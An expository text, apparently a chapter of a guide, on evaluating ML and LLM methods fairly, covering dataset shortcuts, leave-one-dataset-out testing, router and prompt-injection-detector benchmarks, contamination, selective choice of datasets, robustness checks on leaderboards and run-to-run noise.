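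A dataset with mixed labels can contain a shortcut too. RAGTruth is a collection of LLM responses that human annotators checked for hallucinations, statements that the source material does not support. The hallucination rate differs greatly between its three tasks. For Llama 2 7B, the annotators found hallucinations in 86% of responses that turned structured records into prose, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that calls a response hallucinated only if the task was turning records into prose. The rule does not use the response itself, yet its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the LLM's internal activations.

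ReDeEP's result came largely from telling the tasks apart, as its scores within each task confirm. The version with the overall AUC of 0.73 scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 (worse than guessing) on the records task. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a naive rule of this kind, which uses only what is known about an item without reading it, such as its source, task or length.

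They also tested the detectors across datasets. A linear probe on the LLM's activations, trained on RAGTruth, had an AUC of 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on a dataset built from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. Tuning alone can also make a method's performance depend on the dataset used. ReDeEP trains no classifier but has settings to choose, and on a third dataset, Dolly, its AUC was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

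### Leave-one-dataset-out, step by step

The result of an across-dataset split depends on which dataset the researchers happen to leave out. In leave-one-dataset-out, each dataset is the unseen one in turn:

1. Collect several datasets for the same task, and merge any that are near-copies of each other.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Train the method on all the others. Choose its settings, prompt wording and worked examples without looking at the dataset set aside.
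4. Score the method on the dataset set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every dataset has been the unseen one.
6. Do the same for the baseline, and report the score on each dataset as well as any overall figure.

In symbols, the score for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = score(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the method after training on every dataset except Dᵢ. With K datasets, researchers train K times, which takes minutes for a linear classifier and can be prohibitive for a large model.

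If researchers choose settings in step 3 on a random sample drawn from the training datasets, they favour settings that work on familiar data. It is better to leave out each training dataset in turn, train on the rest, and keep the settings that do best on the datasets left out. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) selected most of their methods' settings this way in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, a study of tools that choose between LLMs.

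Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used both random splits and leave-one-dataset-out to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts, inputs meant to make an LLM misbehave. Each classifier is a logistic regression on the activations of one of four LLMs. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. Merging two datasets that were built on the same system prompts left 17, of which six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both.

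| LLM that supplied the activations | AUC, random split | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(One point is 0.01 of AUC. The gaps are as Fomin reports them, but subtracting the two scores in the last row gives a slightly larger gap, 16.9 points.) The change in the first row is larger than it looks. At an AUC of 0.996, the classifier puts four pairs in every thousand in the wrong order. At 0.912, it puts 88 in the wrong order, 22 times as many. All the LLMs scored above 0.99 on the random splits, which also hid large differences between them.

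For six datasets, Fomin compared accuracy on the official test items after training on other items from the same dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The gap ranged from 1.2 points (97.9% against 96.7%) to 25.4 points (94.5% against 69.1%). These gaps only approximate gap(D), since the two scores for a dataset use different sets of items. The spread matters more than any single figure, because the random-split scores don't show which datasets will transfer well. Transfer also depended on the LLM. Accuracy on one unseen dataset of malicious prompts was 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and 0% with Qwen 3.5 2B.

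When all the prompts in a dataset have the same label, a classifier can predict the label just by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier correctly identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Single-label datasets do not explain the whole gap, however, because it was still 12.5 points on five datasets with both labels.

It is not certain that shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin identified 14 features that predicted the label only when particular datasets were in the training data. Removing them changed the AUC by 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they caused the gap. Other features may have carried the same information. Seven standard techniques for improving classifier transfer changed the result by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

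Part of the gap may also come from how the overall AUC is calculated. AUC can't be computed for a dataset with only one label, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all datasets. Those predictions come from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The best threshold did vary widely across unseen datasets. A user would face the same problem, though, because nobody can set the right threshold for data they haven't seen.

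Leave-one-dataset-out testing can misjudge how much performance will drop for users. If all the datasets were built in the same way, the held-out one resembles the others, and the test understates the drop. If the datasets are unlike anything users will send, the test may overstate or understate it.

### A shortcut shared by several datasets

Some shortcuts come from a common way of building datasets. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets. In four of them, the prompt already contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, both written in advance, so the LLM does not generate the answer itself. A detector can then succeed by picking up differences in wording between the two, and training on one such dataset and testing on another may not reveal this.

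Hussain and Kantarcioglu therefore added a text-only control, a score calculated from word overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. The control has no access to the LLM, so it cannot measure whether the model is unsure or making something up. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the most widely used datasets, and 0.89, 0.71 and 0.69 on the other three datasets built in this way.

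If a detector does no better than the control on a dataset, its score there is not evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. DRIFT, the paper's own detector, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when rerun on answers that the LLM generated live. The control also gives a reason to distrust two detectors that scored a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval.

Not every claim collapsed. On HaluBench, a dataset of freely generated answers, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, and both averaged 0.88 over twelve LLMs. They are supervised, meaning that they learn from labelled examples. Several well-known detectors that need no labels did little better than chance on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, the other dataset of live answers, most detectors of both types were close to chance. (The paper's text puts all of them there, while its table lists one at 0.78.)

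DRIFT also transferred poorly to other datasets. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on HaluBench but between 0.48 and 0.60 on each of the other five datasets. The text-only control tests whether a superficial cue could explain a score on one dataset, while the across-dataset split tests whether the score carries over to another.

### When the ranking changes

Methods often lose different amounts of performance on new data, so a within-dataset test can pick the wrong one. Baidya and colleagues trained AI-text detectors on HC3 and tested them on both HC3 and ELI5. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, while ELI5 pairs human answers from a Reddit forum with answers from Mistral 7B.

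| Detector trained on HC3 | AUC on HC3 | AUC on ELI5 | Accuracy on HC3 | Accuracy on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a pretrained language model | 0.999 | 0.974 | 96.8% | 79.7% |
| XGBoost, decision trees on style features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 99.3% | 72.5% |
| Small neural network on short word sequences | 1.000 | 0.830 | 99.2% | 71.2% |

On HC3, the three AUCs differ by 0.0002, and RoBERTa has the lowest accuracy. On ELI5, RoBERTa is clearly best on both measures. A single measure can still mislead, because RoBERTa ranked most LLM texts in ELI5 above most human ones while its accuracy was 17 points lower than on HC3. It gave human texts an average score of 0.41, against 0.06 in HC3, so many of them crossed the fixed threshold of 0.5. A new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but setting one requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

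The cause of these drops is unclear because the two datasets differ in several ways at once. About 69% of the pairs in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so a change of subject is probably not the main reason. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, used a design that can separate the causes. They generated texts with six prompting styles and seven LLMs for four kinds of writing, trained a detector on each combination, and then changed one factor at a time in the test texts. Accuracy was near perfect under the training conditions and dropped substantially under others. The drops were associated with shifts in features such as verb tense and pronoun use, but no single feature explained all of them.

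Rankings can change even more among finished products. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors of malicious text on three benchmarks. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code, while AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate AI agents that call tools. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items in a benchmark and measured the share of malicious items it caught. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1%, but thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it caught 2.1%.

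Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, so of any two detectors, the one that ranked higher on BIPIA also ranked higher on AgentDojo only about half the time. It was 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. None of the three values is significantly different from zero, but with only fifteen detectors, the data cannot rule out a moderate relationship for the last two pairs.

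Rankings by false-alarm rate were more stable. At each detector's default threshold, the rankings on the two agent benchmarks had a τ of 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors kept their order. This stability did not extend to ordinary text. One detector flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench.

### Routers

An LLM router picks which of several models answers each question, usually to save money on easy ones. Routers are hard to tell apart within a dataset. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 routers on five benchmarks with ordinary splits, and the top five differed by 0.22 points of accuracy on average. A nearest-neighbour rule, which picks the model that did best on the training questions most similar to the new one, was among the best two on every benchmark.

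Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, trained twelve routers on one dataset and tested them on others. The score is the area under a curve of answer quality against cost, with a maximum of 100. The nearest-neighbour router with 100 neighbours ranked sixth within datasets, with a score of 76.5, and first across them, with 73.9. It lost 2.6 points, while linear rules, neural networks and other more complex routers lost between 3.3 and 6.7. It led a plain linear router by only 0.2 points across datasets, so its smaller loss is better established than its first-place ranking.

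Torti and colleagues reached a less favourable result in October 2026. They used RouterBench, which combines seven question datasets and records how well 11 LLMs answered and what each answer cost, and SPROUT, a similar collection of six datasets and 13 LLMs. The score of a choice is

utility = quality of the answer − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the user minds paying. They averaged results over 13 values of λ. The table shows scores on RouterBench for three routers that represent questions by standard text embeddings, and for always using the one model with the best training results.

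| Method | Within datasets | Each dataset unseen in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.699 | 0.662 |
| Nearest-neighbour rule, tuned | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| Small neural network | 0.725 | 0.676 |
| Linear (ridge) router | 0.729 | 0.680 |

The tuned nearest-neighbour rule was narrowly the best of the embedding-based routers within datasets but the worst on unseen datasets, where it scored lower than using one model for everything. Torti and colleagues traced the failure to the neighbours. Normally, 95.5% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours come from its own dataset. Without that dataset, a single other dataset supplies 78.4% of them on average. This second dataset resembles the question in topic or format, but it is a poor guide to which model will answer well.

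In the across-dataset test, no router beat the best single model when cost was ignored (λ = 0), but several did when cost was included, as the table shows. These results support the claim that routers save money at similar quality much better than the claim that they improve answers. The benchmarks record only one answer from each model to each question, so some apparent chances to pick a better model may be due to luck.

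Li and Torti et al. reached different conclusions about how well the nearest-neighbour rule transfers. Li trained on one dataset at a time, while Torti et al. trained on all but one, and the two studies used different embeddings and scores. Li compared routers only with a random choice and an ideal router, so it is unclear whether any router beat the best single model on unseen data.

Torti and colleagues also partly repaired the failure by replacing the embeddings with an LLM's internal activations, which raised the score of the rule with 100 neighbours from 0.662 to 0.701 on unseen RouterBench datasets. Keeping the old embeddings but only allowing neighbours with the same answer format (multiple choice or free text) gave 0.697. On SPROUT, the same restriction recovered much less of the gain.

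### Contamination

Changing how the test data are split cannot remove contamination, which is the presence of test items or copies of them in a model's training data. A split controls only the data that the researchers use for training. The LLM was trained beforehand on text that can include public benchmarks, since these are on the web. A dataset held out from the classifier's training can therefore still be in the LLM's training data, as MATH-500 seems to have been for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

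The same holds for tools released already trained. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for material from BIPIA, the benchmark on which PIGuard came first, and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA splits its malicious texts into training and test halves, and none of the test half had leaked. Restricting the evaluation to that half lowered PIGuard's detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%. But the training data also contained 31% of the benchmark's harmless emails, which both halves share. Even the items that had not leaked closely resembled the training data, which is why removing exact copies changed the detection rate so little.

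Training on a text that appears in the test set does not always help a detector catch it. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 malicious texts that Liu inserted into τ-bench, though as short standalone prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the test items containing a text it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on inputs of a similar form but, as far as Liu could find, on none of the benchmarks' contents. For these detectors, the form of the training inputs mattered more than the overlap in wording.

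Liu could audit only two of the fifteen detectors, because the makers of the others had not published enough about their training data. The search also finds only exact copies, not paraphrases, so it gives a lower bound on the overlap. Researchers who can't inspect the training data can instead write new test items or use a test released after the model's training data ended. Liu used a later test to evaluate Llama 3.1 8B as a detector. The model's training data ends in December 2023, six months before the release of AgentDojo, so its detection rate of 55.3% on AgentDojo can't come from memorizing the test.

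How much contamination distorts a comparison depends on the baseline. In the invented example, the checker and the vote use the same LLM, so any memory of the test sentences would probably help both. It would not help the linear classifier on embeddings, which would look weaker than it is. Contamination could also inflate the vote's score on the second dataset, so the 83% there is evidence that the vote works on unfamiliar data only if the LLM had not been trained on that dataset with its labels.

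### One stable kind of data

A hospital checking its own discharge letters may object that it doesn't need a tool that works everywhere. If the letters have a fixed format and the same program always writes the summaries, the best choice might be a tool that fits this format closely, even if it fails on news articles. The evidence partly supports this. Horizon-Labs did well because its training inputs resembled the ones it had to screen, and Liu advises users to choose a detector on that basis. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation would penalise a method for failing on data the hospital will never have.

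The objection justifies a within-dataset test on the hospital's own letters, but not relying on a published within-dataset score, because the published test used someone else's data. The 86% in the invented paper is such a score, so the 74% may better predict how the method will perform on the hospital's letters.

A test on the hospital's own letters can still mislead in two ways. First, conditions can change. For example, the hospital may switch to a new LLM for writing summaries, one of the changes that reduced the accuracy of the AI-text detectors. Testing on letters written later than the training letters would reveal some of the effect of such changes, while a random split would hide it. Second, the letters may contain a shortcut that is stable over time but useless to an editor. If one department's summaries contain most of the errors, a tool can score well overall by flagging that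 department's sentences, as the rule based on task type did on RAGTruth. This would not help an editor find which of those sentences are wrong. Scoring each department separately would expose the problem.

Even if letters from different hospitals look similar, a company that sells the checker to many hospitals is claiming that it works on data from hospitals it wasn't trained on. The company can check this by treating each hospital as a dataset, training on all but one, and testing on the one left out.

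## Testing on several datasets

A clean split and a matched budget make a test on one dataset fair, but the result holds only for that dataset and others like it. Two methods usually have different strengths, so each will do better on some datasets. Readers can't tell from a single win whether the dataset is typical or an exception, or whether the researchers tried several datasets and reported only the one on which their method won.

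### What one dataset leaves open

A true result can mislead even without cheating, as in research on debate among LLM agents. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* that some papers proposing debate methods tested them on mathematics, others on translation or programming, and a few on a new dataset of their own. The datasets hardly overlapped, so their results could not be compared.

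Zhang and colleagues ran five debate methods on nine common benchmarks with four LLMs from 2024. The baseline was a single call with an instruction to think step by step, while each debate used about six calls. Each method was significantly better than the baseline in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

The oldest of the five, Society of Minds, was among those first tested mainly on mathematics. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat the single call on the two mathematics benchmarks, by 2.5 points on MATH and 1.3 points on GSM8K. It tied on MMLU-Pro and lost on the other six benchmarks, including a 10-point loss on the programming benchmark HumanEval. It averaged 2.7 points behind over all nine, although a paper that tested only mathematics would have accurately reported a gain.

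Some of the original wins reappeared. One method beat the baseline on GSM8K and on a set of common-sense questions, but with only one of the four LLMs. Another beat it by more than seven points on HumanEval, though that method runs the code it writes, which the baseline can't do.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested the effect of the datasets more directly, in bioinformatics. They took two methods for sorting cancer patients into subtypes and two for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. For each pair, they reproduced both papers' results, then evaluated each method with the other paper's datasets, competitors and scoring. Three of the four methods did worse than in their original evaluations, mainly because of the different datasets. Four methods are too few to estimate how often this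 happens. Bias is also not the only possible cause, since Nießl and colleagues suggest that a method's developers may have designed it for the field of application they knew best.

### Selective choice of datasets

Authors can also search for datasets on which their new method beats existing ones, which *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) calls "data set bias". Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline and has an even chance of being ahead on any dataset. If its authors try ten datasets, the method will be ahead on at least four of them 83% of the time. If they report only four of those wins, the method will appear to beat the baseline on every dataset they tried.

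Even a bad method can look good on selected datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying sequences of measurements, includes a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every sequence before comparing it with others. The method clearly beat the baseline on all twenty hand-picked datasets, but a test on the whole archive confirmed that it was a poor idea. Someone who saw only the twenty results could not know whether the authors had chosen those datasets before or after computing the results.

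In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can affect a method's ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods, old and new, on a collection of standard datasets and ranked them on every possible subset of a given size. With four datasets, the number most studies report, six methods (46%) came first on at least one subset, and ten (77%) made the top three. With three datasets, seven methods (54%) came first on at least one subset, and twelve (92%) made the top three. Even with six datasets, ten methods (77%) made the top three on at least one subset.

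Methods with uneven results gained most from a favourable choice of datasets. Informer, a Transformer-based forecaster, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a selection of up to five datasets could make it look the best. Exponential smoothing, a classical statistical method, ranked far more consistently. Roque and colleagues did not examine how researchers had actually chosen datasets, so these results show only that such selection is possible. They also found that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

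*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that one recurring problem is papers reporting a result on a benchmark without saying that they used only part of it, or without explaining how they chose that part.

Authors who use a standard collection don't choose the datasets themselves, but the choices made by the collection's makers then affect which methods look good. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. The paper averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks.

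### Choosing datasets in advance

The remedy is to choose the datasets by rules that do not depend on the results. A team can do this in five steps:

1. Write down what data the claim covers, such as English summaries of news, legal and medical documents.
2. List the public datasets that fit, using criteria anyone can check without running a method, such as language, size and quality of labels.
3. Group the datasets that share texts, annotators or a way of generating items.
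4. Use all of them, or draw some at random from each group if testing all of them would cost too much.
5. Publish the list before running anything, and report every result, including losses and failed runs.

The test datasets should include ones on which the strongest baseline first did well, because the new method's developers are unlikely to have picked those to favor their method. Any dataset they used while developing the method is validation data and does not count as a test dataset.

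The list also needs the exact version of each dataset, since researchers often alter them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* examined 37 methods for adding artificial examples and found that 24 had been tested only on two-class problems. For 23 of these, the tests included datasets that originally had more classes and had been reduced to two. A dataset can usually be reduced in several ways, and each produces a different test.

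The first step allows a method for long documents to be tested only on long documents, as long as the claim is limited to them too. The restriction has to be a property of the data that the authors can state beforehand, such as document length, and not whether the method works on a dataset.

### Why similar datasets add little

Testing on ten similar datasets can provide little more evidence than testing on one. In long-term forecasting, *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* (2026) tests its method on eight widely used datasets. Four of them contain measurements from the same two electricity-transformer stations in China, recorded hourly or every 15 minutes. A method that happens to suit those stations could win on up to four of the eight datasets for that reason alone. Research in this field still concentrates on a small set of datasets and metrics, according to *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*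 (2026).

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many independent measurements a collection contains. Their method splits the variation in a table of scores into separate patterns and computes

effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the share of the variation that one pattern explains. If all the benchmarks rank models in the same way, one pattern explains everything and the result is 1. Six unrelated benchmarks would give 6.

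The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models on six benchmarks, came out at 1.7. Scores on two of its benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96, so averaging all six counts nearly the same ability twice. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, from biology to economics, came out at 1.1. Sha and Zhao conclude that differences in task structure add more information than differences in topic. Agent benchmarks also overlap. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a single pattern explained 67% of the variation in benchmark scores among 16 systems.

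These figures apply less directly to a comparison of two methods that use the same LLM. Across thousands of models, large ones do better than small ones on almost everything, which makes benchmarks look alike. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.50 between MATH and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, over all the models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Two datasets that rank models similarly overall can therefore still rank two close competitors differently. For comparing a method with its baseline, two datasets are alike if the gap between the two tends to be similar on both, which nobody knows before running the test. A practical substitute is to choose datasets with different sources, formats and kinds of error.

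### Three checks on a set of results

Oh proposes three checks that go beyond the average score and require no new experiments. Let gᵢ be the method's score minus the baseline's on dataset i, and k the number of datasets.

effect size = mean of the gaps gᵢ / standard deviation of the gaps gᵢ

share of datasets won = number of datasets with gᵢ > 0 / k

breakdown point = smallest number of datasets whose removal wipes out the average lead / k

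A lead fails the checks if the effect size is 0.2 or less, the share of datasets won is 0.6 or less, or the breakdown point is 0.2 or less. The breakdown point is the share of datasets that must be removed, starting with the method's largest gain, before the mean gap is zero or negative.

In the invented example, suppose the colleague now tests the summary checker on the original dataset, A, and on four previously unused ones, B to E. The colleague retrains the checker's classifier within each dataset, so unlike leave-one-dataset-out, this does not test transfer to unseen datasets. The checker scores 1 point higher than the nine-sample vote on A, 9 points higher on B, and 1 point lower on each of C, D and E.

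| Check | Invented checker | A lead fails at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | +1.4 points | – | Ahead |
| Effect size | 1.4 / 4.34 = 0.32 | 0.2 or less | Passes |
| Share of datasets won | 2 of 5 = 0.4 | 0.6 or less | Fails |
| Breakdown point | 1 of 5 = 0.2 | 0.2 or less | Fails |

The checker's average lead is larger than its one-point lead on the original dataset, but it comes entirely from B. The checker loses on three of the five datasets, and without B its mean gap is −0.5. A paper that reported only averages would omit these results and seem to have strengthened its case.

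These checks have limits. The effect size compares the mean gap with how much the gaps vary. A method that gains a tenth of a point on every dataset therefore has a very large effect size but may still be worthless, so authors also need to set the smallest gain worth having, in points. With fewer than five datasets, the breakdown check can't fail, because removing one dataset removes at least a quarter of them.

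How authors count datasets can also change the verdict. Suppose C, D and E turn out to be three samples from one newspaper archive, and the colleague merges them into one dataset with a gap of −1. The invented checker now wins on two of three datasets, with an effect size of 0.57 and a breakdown point of 0.33, and passes all three checks. This is a good reason to group similar datasets before seeing any results, and to test on more than three kinds of dataset.

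### Ten public benchmarks

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025. For each one, Oh compared every pair among the 20 models with the best averages (14 for the two forecasting leaderboards) and tested whether the lead of the model with the better average passed each check. The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed. TSFM-Bench, the forecasting benchmark, appears twice because it has two error measures.

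| Leaderboard | Datasets or tasks | Effect size | Share won | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (LLMs, knowledge) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (LLMs, mixed tasks) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
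| TabArena, two classes (tables) | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, quantities | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Of all 1,702 pairs, 52% failed at least one check. The rate was below half on four leaderboards, including the two that test LLMs on text, so the overall figure overstates the problem for LLMs. The two forecasting rows compare the same models on the same data. The rate is higher with squared error because squaring gives large errors more weight, so one unusual dataset can dominate the average. The 72 forecasting tasks also come from only 18 datasets, each used with several forecast lengths.

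Most of these pairs compare models ranked too low to support a state-of-the-art claim. On MMLU, 53% of the pairs among the top ten models failed at least one check, compared with 20% among the top 60. A narrow lead of one top model over another is therefore less likely to hold up than the table suggests.

Adding tasks did not lower the failure rate on MMLU. With seven of its 57 subjects, 30% of pairs failed at least one check, compared with 41% with 27 subjects and 39% with all 57. Oh argues that the tasks in one benchmark share sources and design, so more of them add little independent evidence. That is plausible, but the checks also contribute. They measure how large and how even a lead is, and extra tasks make those measurements more exact without making the lead larger. With seven subjects, chance often lifts the leader's effect size above 0.2, so a lead can look stronger on a small test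 than it is.

The MMLU result is therefore consistent with the finding by Roque and colleagues that six datasets are safer than three. They measured how often testing on a small set of datasets identifies the wrong method as better, and their datasets came from different fields. Testing on more datasets makes it easier to identify the better method, but if its lead depends on a few of them, the lead is still narrow.

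### Are the checks too strict?

A lead fails if it misses any one of three checks, so a reader could object that a high failure rate is unsurprising. Oh replies that each threshold is lenient, since a method passes the second check by winning on just over 60% of datasets, while earlier work recommended 75%. Oh also says that the checks catch different weaknesses and that failure rates stay high with looser thresholds. In Oh's view, a result that fails a check can still be published, but the claim should be worded more cautiously.

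The table contains a better answer to the objection than the reply does. If failures on the three checks were independent, 67% of pairs on MMLU would fail at least one. Only 39% do, because mostly the same pairs fail several checks. On every leaderboard, the share of pairs that fail at least one check is at most 11 percentage points higher than the share that fail the most commonly failed check, so having three chances to fail adds little. But this overlap also weakens Oh's point that the checks catch different weaknesses.

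The remaining objection concerns the breakdown check, which 47% of all pairs fail when it is applied alone. The check always removes the datasets on which the leader did best, so it describes the worst case, not what would happen if datasets were missing at random. Its 20% threshold comes from robust statistics, where it applies to estimates such as averages, and there is no basis in that field for treating 20% as the right limit for a ranking.

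The headline figure is also sensitive to the thresholds. When Oh lowers the required share of wins from 60% to 50%, the overall share of pairs that fail a check drops to 49%, with a range of 35% to 75% across leaderboards. Oh writes that the rate stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient threshold, but it is below 50% on five of them in the paper's tables. "About half" is therefore a safer summary than "more than half".

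Oh accepts that an average is a reasonable way to pick a model when someone has to pick one, but the invented checker shows an exception. If dataset B consists of legal contracts, a law firm should care about the nine-point gain there and ignore the mean of 1.4, while a newspaper would do better with the vote. Before relying on B, the law firm would want a second dataset of contracts, because nine points on one dataset could be luck again. Until someone runs that test, an accurate summary is that the checker beat the vote on two of five datasets and that its average lead came entirely from one of them.

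## Telling a real difference from noise

In the invented example, the summary checker scores one point higher than the nine-sample vote on the original dataset, a difference of five sentences out of 500. If the colleague repeated the test on 500 other sentences from the same source, the checker might lead by three points, or the vote might score higher. Noise is the part of a score that would change in such a repeat with both methods unchanged.

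### Where the noise comes from

One source is the choice of test items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole supply. For a method that gets a share p of n independent questions right,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

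and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The checker's 86% on 500 sentences therefore means 86 ± 3 points. A score of 30% on 30 questions means 30 ± 16.

The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several at once. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error on DROP tripled. In the invented example, sentences from the same summary form such groups.

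Random sampling of answers is another source, since a model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. If a researcher collects K answers to each question and averages their scores,

variance of the score = (V_items + V_answers / K) / n

where V_items measures how much the chance of a correct answer differs between questions, and V_answers how much a single answer varies around that chance. Suppose those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but even unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions reduce it.

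Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove this variation. A model that answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may then always get the first right and the second wrong. This increases the differences between questions, so the score can become a less precise estimate of performance on new questions. Setting the temperature to zero also changes the method being tested.

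Greedy decoding does not make runs identical either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digit, and that order depends on how the software spreads the work over the chips. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after that token may differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9 points on a 30-question mathematics test and 1 point on MATH-500. The 32-bit format nearly eliminated the variation, but it needs more memory and computation.

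The scores of agents that run programs also depend on the machine they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tests one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Some of the extra successes came from fewer crashes, and others from approaches that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

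Training also adds noise. The invented checker's developers trained its classifier once, from one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Another seed would have produced a slightly different classifier, with different verdicts on many sentences at once. Seeing this variation requires training the classifier again with other seeds.

### How far scores move between runs

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a three-point gain reported from a single run can be one extra correct answer. In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much such scores vary when the model stays the same. They tested released models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same program and type of chip throughout and settings tuned for each model. They ran each model with ten seeds on the three small competition sets and three on the larger benchmarks.

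Ten of the models were a small DeepSeek reasoning model and nine versions of it that other teams had trained further. Their standard deviations between seeds ranged from 3.3 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and from 0.1 to 1.9 points on MATH-500.

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the new runs, its three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they started from. The largest lead, 2.6 points, is smaller than its standard error of 2.9 points for averages of ten runs. Another version, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%, a lead of about three standard errors, and also led by 8 points on AIME 2025.

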